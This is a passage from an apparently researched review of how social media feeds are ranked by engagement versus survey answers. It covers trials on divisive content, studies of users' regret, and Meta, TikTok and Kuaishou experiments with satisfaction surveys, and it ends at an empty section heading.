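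A feed made of temptation goods should be enjoyable at the time and regretted later. Users enjoyed the engagement feed less than the alternative, which is better explained by unpleasant posts that attract reactions than by posts that people enjoy too much.

Participants were not significantly more likely to like, share or write divisive posts when the feed showed them more of these. But Brady and colleagues calculated that the trial could have missed large changes in engagement: falls of up to about 50–70% and rises of up to about 100–175%, depending on the kind of content.

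Hardly any participants engaged with divisive posts. In Brady's view, small groups write most of these posts and supply most of the reactions to them, and an algorithm that counts the whole community's reactions then spreads the posts to everyone else. This failure differs from the one in the story of the crisps because users are shown the posts as a result of other people's reactions, so better self-control would not help them.

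The trial could not measure how the feeds affected time spent on the platform or retention, because Brady and colleagues required participants to log in twice a day and to react or post at least three times a week. They excluded 359 people who missed more than three weekly surveys and 166 who were active in fewer than five weeks. Slightly more people dropped out of the chronological group, though the difference could be due to chance. As planned, the researchers filled in participants' missing answers with the average for their group, which makes the results look more certain than they are. However, they reached the same conclusions when they repeated the main analyses with looser exclusion rules.

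### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested alternatives to the normal ranking on Facebook, X and Reddit. Their browser extension intercepted posts before they appeared on the screen and changed their selection or order. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and covered 9,386 people, whom the researchers assigned to that ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

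| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) | Estimated direction of time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant | Up |
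| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant | Down |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings | −0.044 | Up |

Averaged over the five rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, differences of 12 to 22 seconds. Though small, the increase on X means that the platform's normal ranking was not the one that kept these people on the site longest.

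In an earlier ten-day trial on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw less hostile content spent less time there and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The two results may differ because the trials changed different posts, or because users need longer than ten days to adapt. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that adjustment takes about three months.

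Participants also reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of survey answers. The survey asked whether, in the previous two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. Most of the decline came from two rankings, Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The ranking that moved insults and outrage down had no significant effect on the index.

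Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people would spend less time and have a better experience if the normal feeds had held them mainly through temptation and the alternatives had removed it. People on Facebook and Reddit spent less time but did not report a better experience, while people on X spent more time. The trial therefore provides no sign that these rankings freed people from unwanted scrolling. This conclusion is limited because the researchers chose the rankings to reduce polarisation, not to make feeds easier to leave.

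A feed can score worse without being worse. Someone who sees more news about a war will probably report more content that is "bad for the world", but may still think they were right to read it. Stray and colleagues do not know why the scores fell. They suggest that negative news can upset people, that posts contradicting one's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that the two rankings may have displaced posts people valued. They found that Add News had no significant effect on people's knowledge of the news. An improvement would have strengthened the case for it as a civic benefit.

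The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants' phones kept showing the normal feeds. The effects could be larger if a platform changed its ranking everywhere. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the last survey. The researchers found no sign that any one ranking caused more people to drop out than the others.

### Divisive content as a harm in its own right

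Hostile posts could do harm by making people think worse of their political opponents, even if users wanted to see every one. Researchers use the term affective polarisation for dislike of the other party, as distinct from disagreement about policy. They often measure it by asking people to rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then taking the gap between the rating for their own party and the rating for the other.

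Immediately after reading tweets, Milli and colleagues' participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political out-group if the algorithm had picked the tweets. Over a longer period, Stray and colleagues' rankings narrowed the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That is a small change, but it would undo about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Piccardi and colleagues achieved a similar change of 2.1 degrees by moving hostile posts lower in the feed.

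Results for chronological feeds are mixed. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarisation over periods of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation either, but the algorithmic feed in their trial made people's political opinions more conservative. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release on the study, adds that the effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. On Bluesky, by contrast, people with the chronological feed felt less animosity towards the other party than people with the engagement feed, according to a referee's summary of Brady and colleagues' results. That outcome was exploratory, but it suggests that removing engagement ranking may reduce animosity in some settings and not in others.

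A feed can also distort what people believe about one another. In the Bluesky trial, people with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did. They also misjudged how inappropriate others found toxic posts, but two accounts from Brady's university disagree about the direction. According to the news release, users underestimated it, while according to Kellogg Insight, they overestimated it. Both accounts describe the direction as a surprise. Brady's explanation supports the Kellogg Insight version, because he says toxic posts often attract criticism, so people who see many of them also see many objections.

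Correcting for impulse would not necessarily reduce these harms. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same in the simulated feed based on stated preferences, so many people apparently say they want it, or at least do not mind it. To reduce it, a platform would have to give weight to the interests of people other than the reader and accept that some readers would object.

Trials that change the feeds of scattered individuals also leave out how people influence one another and how authors adapt. Pisani and colleagues studied some of these collective effects by simulating the Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. In their model, switching everyone to a chronological feed modestly reduced retweeting, spread users' attention over more politicians and news outlets, and made the audiences of different camps overlap more. They also designed a recommender that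 increased retweets while still spreading attention and increasing overlap, but these two improvements were only about a tenth as large as with the chronological feed. The simulation keeps the posts by politicians and news outlets fixed, so it cannot show whether they would have written less divisive posts for a different feed.

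## What users report about regret, and how far such reports can be trusted

The people in those audits and trials rated posts and reported their moods, but researchers rarely asked whether they regretted how they had spent the time. Regret involves comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different choice, so it is closer to a considered judgement than a like is.

Regret is an imperfect test for temptation goods, because a temptation good is something a person doesn't want beforehand, and regret comes afterwards. Someone can look forward to a series all week and regret watching it because the ending was poor. Someone else can plan to stay off their phone, give in, and be glad of the break.

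### Surveys, prompts and evening reviews

The easiest method is to ask people once. At the start of their phone experiment, Allcott and colleagues asked people whether they used their phones too much. A one-off survey can reach thousands of people, but each has to sum up weeks or months of use from memory.

Researchers can instead ask about one session at a time. For *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues installed an app on the phones of 21 people aged 18 to 33, most of them undergraduates. When participants left one of 12 monitored apps, the phone prompted them to rate their regret from 1 to 7. The researchers collected ratings for 1,445 sessions in a week, an average of 69 per person.

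*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that ran software on the phones of 17 Android users for a week. In a sample of sessions, the software prompted participants to say why they were opening an app and then took a screenshot every five seconds. At 8 p.m., participants looked through the screenshots and reported how strongly they agreed that they regretted each session. They rated 3,946 sessions, covering about 183 hours.

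Guo and colleagues asked for ratings in the evening partly because regret takes thought, so an instant answer may be less reliable. By then, people also know whether they finished their work. But a bad mood at 8 p.m. could affect the ratings for the whole day, and neither an instant nor an evening rating reflects tiredness the next morning. Guo and colleagues note that psychologists have found people regret their actions more in the short term and their omissions more in the long term. A same-day rating will therefore capture regret about a wasted half hour more readily than regret about a friendship neglected over years of scrolling.

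Asking users about their app use can also change what they report. A person who has to say why they are opening Instagram may scroll less aimlessly than usual, or feel worse about it.

### The sessions people regret

In Guo and colleagues' study, people most regretted sessions they began with no specific goal, followed by sessions they began to browse social media. They felt less regret about sessions they began to find entertainment or information, and the least about those they began to communicate or get something done.

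To find out what people did inside the apps, the researchers had a language model sort 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit into seven activities. The model agreed with human coders on 79% of a test set. The researchers left out X because even the human coders struggled to tell its recommended feed from its feed of followed accounts. Participants most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or on comments, followed by sessions spent on posts from accounts they followed. They regretted messaging and searching least. After the researchers accounted for activity, intention and session length, the difference between apps narrowly missed statistical significance.

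In many sessions, people drifted from what they had opened the app to do. When they opened a social media app to communicate, only 37% of the screenshots showed messaging, while 21% showed recommended posts. Drift from browsing to messaging was rare. When people set out to browse, 2% of the screenshots showed messaging. Participants felt slightly more regret about sessions that drifted. On Instagram, they tended to start with messages and posts from accounts they followed, then move towards recommended posts after about a minute.

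This fits a model in which people choose on reflection to open the app and then lose control of the visit. But recommended posts were not randomly assigned. People may turn to them when they are tired or avoiding work, and might have regretted anything they did in that state. The sample was also small and highly educated, with ten of the 17 participants holding professional or doctoral degrees.

Ahmed and colleagues asked participants after each session whether they had spent less or more time than they had intended. The answers had a correlation of 0.48 with regret, compared with 0.20 for the session's actual length. When the researchers put both measures into one statistical model, the coefficient for length halved, from 0.36 to 0.18, while the one for overrunning barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.72. This is consistent with people regretting the extra time but not the time they had intended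 to spend.

However, participants reported staying longer than they intended and feeling regret in the same survey, after the session. Someone who already feels bad may conclude that they never meant to stay so long. Researchers could avoid this by asking people at the start how long they plan to stay.

Ahmed and colleagues summarise earlier studies with similar findings. In a study of 86,402 sessions, Kai Lukoff and colleagues (2018) found that opening the app out of habit predicted how meaningful people found a session, but the session's length did not. Hyunsung Cho and colleagues (2021) found that people often regretted scrolling through feeds and recommendations but rarely messaging or posting.

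People also regretted sessions more when they needed the time for something else. Between midnight and 10 a.m., regret was 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale, after adjusting for session length. Ahmed and colleagues also list higher regret after the use of a productivity app among their main findings, but the estimated increase is only 0.18 points, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.42, so there may be no effect. The average rating across all sessions was 3.46, a little below the midpoint, so people seem to regret some sessions and not social media use in general.

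Ahmed and colleagues then tried to predict regret before a session began, using phone records and a cheap smartwatch that measured heart rate, skin temperature and movement. They counted a session as regretted if the person rated their regret above their own median. Given one regretted session and one other, their model picked out the regretted one 73% of the time with phone data and 74% with the watch as well, if it had been trained on other sessions from the same people. For people not in the training data, the figures were 54% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

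Even the 74% may overstate the model's performance. The researchers randomly split each person's sessions between training and testing, so sessions from the same day could fall into both groups. The model relied heavily on the previous day's screen time and step count, which are the same for every session on a given day. It may therefore have learned to recognize particular bad days, which would not help it predict sessions on new days.

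### Asking people to choose news for someone else

Researchers can also compare what people click on with what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half of the posts came from sources the researchers classed as low-quality, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan sites. Participants then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but had not engaged with those sources significantly more than with the low-quality ones.

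The set-up encouraged such a gap. The researchers told participants to react instinctively in the first task, with a timer on the screen, and to think about an ideal in the second. They also defined a gap loosely, as engaging with a low-quality post and later giving that category one coin or less. One coin is hardly a rejection, since spreading the coins evenly would give each post only 1.25. The researchers also excluded four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to study how people explain it. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is.

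People may say they want serious news because it makes them look good. To reduce that pressure, the researchers asked participants to design a feed for someone else: a 24-year-old activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a 21-year-old conservative. Each participant ranked 15 posts, removed any they thought unsuitable, and then compared the result with a ranking by engagement. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random orderings did and put more reliable sources at the top.

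Choosing for someone else makes it less embarrassing to admit a taste for trivia, but participants may have prescribed balance and accuracy for a stranger without wanting much of either themselves. The researchers acknowledge this possible difference. As a partial check, they compared the designed feeds with the coins, which concerned participants' own ideal feeds. The coins matched the designed feeds better than they matched the engagement ranking.

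Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves running a social media company or wanted to surprise the user. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. On a real feed, those two would also have clicked on things that contradicted their stated preferences, but from lack of knowledge rather than impulse.

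### A trial that measured wanting and liking separately

If people can want to continue something they no longer enjoy, as Berridge and Robinson's work suggests, researchers need to ask about wanting and liking separately. They rarely do, but one trial of conversational AI did. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults chat with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged friendship, and randomly assigned participants to them.

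After each chat, participants rated how likeable and engaging the model was. Once a week they reported how sad they felt when conversations ended, which the researchers treated as a sign of wanting. At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same period, and faster with the warmer versions.

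| Change over four weeks | Liked the AI more | Liked the AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted it more | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not want it more | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the AI more while liking it less are weak evidence by themselves. About a quarter of people would be in that group by chance if the two trends were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as to fall. The random assignment provides better evidence, because for every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person ended up in the group. The warmer versions had no discernible benefit for participants' emotional or social health.

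Kirk and colleagues also checked the answers against behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (66 points against 36), so the self-reports had some connection with what people did. But sadness at losing a companion differs from an urge to open an app, and because the study had participants chat every weekday, it couldn't show who would have come back unprompted. The trial shows that the two measures can diverge, but not how often they do in a video feed.

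### Flattering answers, poor memory and learned guilt

The desire to look good could distort regret ratings as well as news preferences, since it is respectable to regret scrolling. Researchers can reduce this problem by hiding what they are comparing, as the Twitter audit did by shuffling its two feeds together. People can also show that they mean what they say by spending money, as they did in the phone experiment when they paid to keep their time limits.

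Memory is a separate difficulty. Mahalingham (2022) warns that researchers who relate people's estimates of their social media use to anxiety or sleep may be studying perceived rather than actual use. Logs and screenshots largely solve this problem, but people must still remember what they had intended. Ahmed and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between participants' regret and how long they took to answer the prompt, but they kept only answers given within an hour, so this is little evidence about ratings made at the end of a day or a month.

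The hardest objection to answer is that people may have learned to feel guilty about using feeds. According to Nautilus, the US Surgeon General warned in 2023 that excessive use of social media could affect the brain much as substance abuse does. Someone who has heard such warnings for years may report regretting an hour that they enjoyed and that did them no harm.

General guilt would raise regret about every session, though. It would not explain why the same people regret recommended posts but not messages, or why some of Guo and colleagues' participants felt good about browsing they had chosen deliberately. One said they were less likely to regret Facebook if they were giving themselves "a nice break" than if they were putting something off.

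This reply is good but incomplete, because people also publicly criticize algorithms and endless feeds in particular. When participants reviewed their screenshots, they could see which posts a platform had recommended, and they may have known which ones they were supposed to regret. Researchers could test this better by mixing recommended posts with posts from followed accounts, removing the labels, and checking whether the difference in regret remains.

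### When people call a habit an addiction

Kirk and colleagues cite a figure that half of Americans describe themselves as addicted to their phones. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood doubted that such descriptions were accurate. For *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), they surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. According to SocPortal's *Instagram users overestimate their "addiction" to the social network, study reveals*, about 18% felt at least partly addicted, but only 2% showed possible symptoms of addiction. Anderson and Wood also found 4,383 news articles that used "addiction" for social media use and only 50 that used "habit".

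Calling heavy use an addiction may itself do harm. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* describes a second study, of 824 users, in which framing heavy use as addiction was associated with feeling less in control. Users also blamed themselves and the platform more, according to Nature Asia (2025). People who believe they are addicted may see little point in simple steps such as turning off notifications.

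Other researchers report far higher rates. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies that put the rate among university students at 18.4%. Students are much younger than Anderson and Wood's participants, which may explain some of the difference. The questionnaires are also disputed. Gunschera et al. (2026) point out that the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale bases its items on symptoms of substance addiction, such as tolerance, withdrawal and relapse, and warn that this can make normal behaviour look like illness.

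Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5-TR and ICD-11, lists social network addiction as a separate disorder, according to *Bullying, cyberbullying, and social network addiction among adolescents*. So when Anderson and Wood say that people overestimate their addiction, they are judging it by a contested list of symptoms. That list could also miss cases. The Independent quotes the argument that people who have come to see constant checking as normal are less likely to recognise it as an impairment. The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), would reserve the word "addiction" for the small number of people who cannot stop despite serious impairment.

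The regret can still be real. Habits "can clash with people's goals", as ScienceBlog wrote in its account of the study, and a person can want to lose a habit that no clinician would treat. Anderson and Wood's results give reason to distrust answers to "Are you addicted?" as a measure of severity. They cast less doubt on answers to "Did you stay longer than you meant to?", because that question doesn't require people to diagnose themselves.

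### Which preferences should count

Even if reports of regret were perfectly reliable, there would still be a philosophical question about why someone's regret in the morning should count for more than their enjoyment of an hour of videos the night before.

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known argument for giving priority to the desires people endorse on reflection. He distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire to watch another video, from second-order desires about which of those desires to have or act on. He held that people make a desire their own by identifying with it on reflection, and that someone who acts against the desires they endorse is in a sense estranged from themselves. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies this to feeds, arguing that people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse. On this account, recommender systems frustrate those desires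 because they rely on behaviour, which carries little information about what users endorse.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen attacked revealed preference. He objected that economists use a single ranking of options to describe a person's choices, their welfare and their view of what they ought to do, although these can differ. The cyclist who corrected a false claim about road taxes, for example, chose to reply but didn't enjoy it or want more such claims. Sen proposed that people also rank the rankings, so someone can prefer one set of tastes while living with another. His argument shows that choices can mislead, but it doesn't prove that the ranking a person prefers on reflection should always prevail.

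Critics doubt that reflection has any special authority. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires, so they add to a conflict without settling it. The economist Robert Sugden argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that psychologists have not found a rational inner self with true preferences that impulses distort, and that people's preferences can change from one moment to the next without being mistaken. Ahmed and colleagues favour a psychological account that gives Sugden some support. It treats self-control as a single calculation rather than a struggle between two systems. At each moment, a person weighs the expected reward against the effort and whatever they would have to give up.

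People's reflective views may also be less their own than they seem. A user whose parents treated leisure as laziness might love silly videos and disapprove of loving them. By Frankfurt's test, the disapproval counts as the user's own view, but the user may have simply absorbed it from the parents. If a platform replaced the videos with lectures because of that disapproval, critics would call the change paternalistic and say it gives no weight to idle pleasure.

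Defenders can reply that a feed has to rank something first, and that ranking by clicks also favors one part of the user over another. Asking users what they want is also less paternalistic than letting the platform's staff decide that gossip is bad for them. People who reflect on their time do not seem to condemn idleness itself. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, the correlation between how meaningful a session felt and how much people regretted it was only −0.18, so people often felt little regret about a pointless session. A feed that followed their reflective preferences might still show plenty of silly videos when they had chosen to relax.

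Brown accepts that reflective desires do not always exist before a person looks for them. In one of Brown's examples, a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents doesn't realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks about her future. Recommendations can help in the same way, by prompting people to ask whether a suggestion suits them. But they can also mislead people who don't know why an item appeared and take it as a discovery about themselves, so Brown wants recommenders that users can control and that show why each item was recommended. Similarly, when participants in a study of regret spend an evening reviewing screenshots, the review may create some of the regret that the study records. Brown's account suggests that such regret could still be genuine self-knowledge.

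The two sides disagree mainly about time that people enjoy and later regret. If someone neither enjoyed a session nor endorses it afterwards, a critic of paternalism has no pleasure to defend. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they enjoyed each session, so their data cannot show how much of the regretted time people had enjoyed.

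## Platforms' own trials of ranking by survey answers

Guo's and Ahmed's teams questioned 38 people in total, and neither could change what those people saw. A platform can question thousands of users a day and reorder their feeds according to the answers. Engineers at Meta, TikTok and the Chinese video app Kuaishou have recently published results from doing this.

### From clicks to watch time to star ratings

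YouTube at first treated a click as a sign that a viewer wanted a video. In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, who helped build its recommendation system, describes a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match and clicks on one video after another, but finds only people talking about it. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the ranking. Views immediately fell by 20%, but retention rose in the long run, according to an industry review, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The review draws on a day-long workshop with 18 people from platforms and research institutions, and on published and leaked documents.

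Watch time also includes viewing that people regret. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video gets four or five. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who don't answer. YouTube now says on its help page that the system should maximise "long-term viewer satisfaction". The company overrides the answers in some cases, and would not recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, for example, however satisfied its viewers were.

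Facebook continued to rely on behaviour but changed which behaviour it rewarded. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family, citing research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe the internal points system for these "meaningful social interactions", in which a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. According to the leaked documents they used, Facebook also had a commercial motive, because comments and original posts had been declining and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

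As Zuckerberg had predicted, people spent less time on Facebook, while the number who used it each day mostly improved. But publishers and political parties found that outrage attracted comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

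Facebook's experiments gave a more favourable picture. In one, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. In another, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Such comparisons don't measure the effect of publishers responding to the new ranking with angrier posts, because people with the old ranking see those posts too.

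A company that says it ranks by satisfaction may mean several things, because platforms have objectives at different levels. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the ranking formula uses predicted reactions, but engineers decide whether to launch a change by tracking clicks, views and content quality, typically for one or two weeks. Teams are responsible for the combined effect of their changes over six to twelve months, and the company has targets such as daily users and revenue. A platform can therefore add survey answers to the formula but still choose whether to keep them based on retention.

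### How a few answers become a score for every video

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. A platform starts by showing a question after a random sample of views. Random sampling matters because a small number of very active users supply most of the likes and comments. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of views and that users click on fewer than 2% of the surveys, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Kuaishou also shows the survey only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it gets few answers about videos that people rejected at once.

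The platform then has to correct for who answers. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does this. A second model predicts how likely each user is to answer, and engineers weight each answer by one divided by that probability. Suppose TikTok surveys 1,000 keen users about a video, of whom 10% answer, and 1,000 reluctant users, of whom 1% answer. If 80% of the keen users and 40% of the reluctant ones like the video, 60% of all those surveyed like it. Among the raw answers, the share is 76%, because 100 of the 110 answers come from keen users. Counting each keen user's answer 10 times and each reluctant user's answer 100 times gives the correct estimate of 60%.

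This correction works only if the second model accounts for what makes people answer. If reluctant users respond only when a video delights them, their answers will be unrepresentative, and the weights will make each answer count 100 times. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may answer at random.

Next, engineers train a model on the answers to estimate what any user would say about any video. These estimates are rough, and one platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. The models also depend heavily on behaviour, since both of Meta's take the main ranking system's predictions of users' actions as inputs. A platform that uses surveys therefore still relies on behaviour, but interprets it differently. If the inputs are the same for the cyclist with a broken bicycle and the student with an exam, the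 model will predict the same answer for both.

Finally, the platform raises or lowers videos according to the predicted answers. TikTok adds terms to a weighted sum like X's:

score = Σ (weight of survey answer × predicted probability of that answer) + score from likes, follows and other actions

A negative weight on "I don't like it" moves down videos that the user would probably dislike. Kuaishou's engineers changed the ranking model itself. They worried that the abundant watch-time data would outweigh the few survey answers, so they gave the answers a small set of separate parameters. During training, an additional term pushes the main model towards videos that users called satisfying and away from ones they did not.

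### Meta's True Interest Survey

In January 2026 Meta described a system of this kind for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day, it asks people in randomly selected viewing sessions "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse and sorts them into two classes, in effect match and no match. It then trains a small extra layer on top of its ranking model to predict the class. Meta compared this User True Interest Survey model with the rules of thumb it had used to infer interests.

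| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted matches that users confirmed) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of actual matches that the method found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy (share of all videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The three figures in each column imply that users considered about 39% of the videos a match. Predicting that no video matched would therefore have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules were. Those rules were a poor guide to what people said interested them. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it selects still do not match.

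Meta gave a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demoted those with low predicted interest. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. In its post, Meta reports that retention improved too, but gives no figure. It also doesn't say which actions make up total engagement or how long the tests lasted, so the 5.2% is hard to compare with the much smaller changes that other teams report.

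The better ratings show that the system did what Meta trained it to do. They are weaker evidence that users were better off, because people can be interested in something they did not want to spend the evening on. The student watching a sixth repair video the night before an exam could truthfully give the top answer. Asking about interests therefore cannot show whether the extra engagement came from higher quality or greater moreishness.

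### Asking users whether they will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked users about the future. The team compared three survey questions on a large platform's video feed in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They ran each survey separately and showed it after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped.

The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day. The baseline model used the person's activity that day and over the past 28 days, their reactions to the video, the video's topic, and details such as age group. The researchers added the answers to one question at a time. They looked separately at people with little past engagement, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

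| Information used | Number of answers | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little past engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus how likely they were to return for similar posts | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus how well the video matched their interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Plus whether the video was worth their time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |

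Only the question about returning improved the predictions by a statistically significant amount. The researchers therefore trained a model to estimate the probability *p* that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" for any given video, leaving out neutral answers. They adjusted the ranking as follows:

if *p* is above 0.76: new score = old score + α

if *p* is below 0.38: new score = old score − β × (0.38 − *p*)

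Videos in between keep their old score. Engineers choose α and β. In the example of X's formula, the quarrel about cyclists scored 0.247 and the repair guide 0.157. Suppose α is 0.05, β is 0.5, and *p* is 0.20 for the quarrel and 0.80 for the guide. The quarrel's score falls to 0.157, the guide's rises to 0.207, and the guide ranks first. If *p* were 0.45 for the quarrel, its score would stay at 0.247 and it would still rank first.

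The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosts would be correct, and the lower one so that 60% of demotions would be correct. The user would therefore have rated about four in ten of the demoted videos positively.

In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (margin of error 0.026), or about one extra visit for every 3,300. The effects on complaints were larger. Negative feedback fell by 1.5%, use of the "not interested" button by 2.6% and the prevalence of reported content by 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues list only statistically significant changes. The list doesn't include time spent, so readers cannot tell whether it stayed the same or the researchers left it out for another reason. They acknowledge that next-day predictions and a two-week test do not show that users benefit in the longer run.

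### Why "worth your time" did not predict return

Answers to the question about returning could improve the predictions by revealing people's plans, which may have little to do with the video. The baseline model includes people's past activity but not their plans. Someone who opens the app on the train every morning knows they will be back tomorrow, and someone about to delete it knows they won't, whatever they thought of the last clip.

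One result fits this explanation. For people with little past engagement, whose plans are hardest to infer from their history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than a like, share or comment did. Researchers could test the explanation by asking the same person about several videos and checking whether differences between the answers predict anything. The fall in complaints during the live test suggests that the answers do contain some information about the videos.

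Participants in the workshop said that "worth your time" also sets a low bar, and that people rarely choose anything but the top two points of a five-point scale. The answers still carried some information, since in the Meta study they had a correlation of 0.63 with answers to the question about returning.

Alternatively, people may come back the next day whether or not the videos were worth their time. They could return out of habit or temptation, or because their friends use the same platform. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier work on users who return out of compulsion or for lack of alternatives. The survey answers could then be accurate but useless for predicting whether people return.

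Of the three questions, only "worth your time" refers to what the user gives up by watching, which is *W* in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A user who scrolls compulsively could answer "not at all" to that question and "very likely" to the one about returning. A platform that selects questions by how well they predict retention would keep the question about returning and drop "worth your time". Yet answers to the dropped question can improve a feed in other ways. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

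### Surveys that platforms check against behaviour

Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, a new ranking based on the answers raised satisfied answers by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and watch time by about 0.5% in both. Seven-day retention rose by 0.04%. TikTok also asks users whether a video is inappropriate. Its survey model reduced reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, and one set of improvements to the model raised long-term retention by 0.01%.

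These trials are good evidence that surveys can help a platform remove videos that people immediately dislike. Temptation goods are harder to detect because people enjoy them while watching, which is when the survey question appears.

The way engineers validate the surveys adds to this problem. Li and colleagues checked theirs by showing that satisfied answers went with more engagement than usual and dissatisfied answers with less. This shows that people were not answering at random. But a survey that could detect temptation would sometimes contradict watch time, and under this test that would count against it. Li and colleagues also include watch time and time in the app among their "user satisfaction metrics", as does *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a later test that builds on their system. By that definition, someone who finds what they wanted and leaves early counts as less satisfied.

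Surveying users at a different time might help. Some platforms told the workshop that they ask people about their last session when they next open the app, which gives regret time to develop but misses everyone who has stopped coming back. The most direct test for temptation would be to ask people before a session what they would like to watch and for how long, but none of the published trials did this.

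Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking users whether a post makes them angry and asking whether it would make other people angry. A platform that tries several wordings has some freedom to choose the one that gives convenient results.

### The changes that platforms keep and the results they publish

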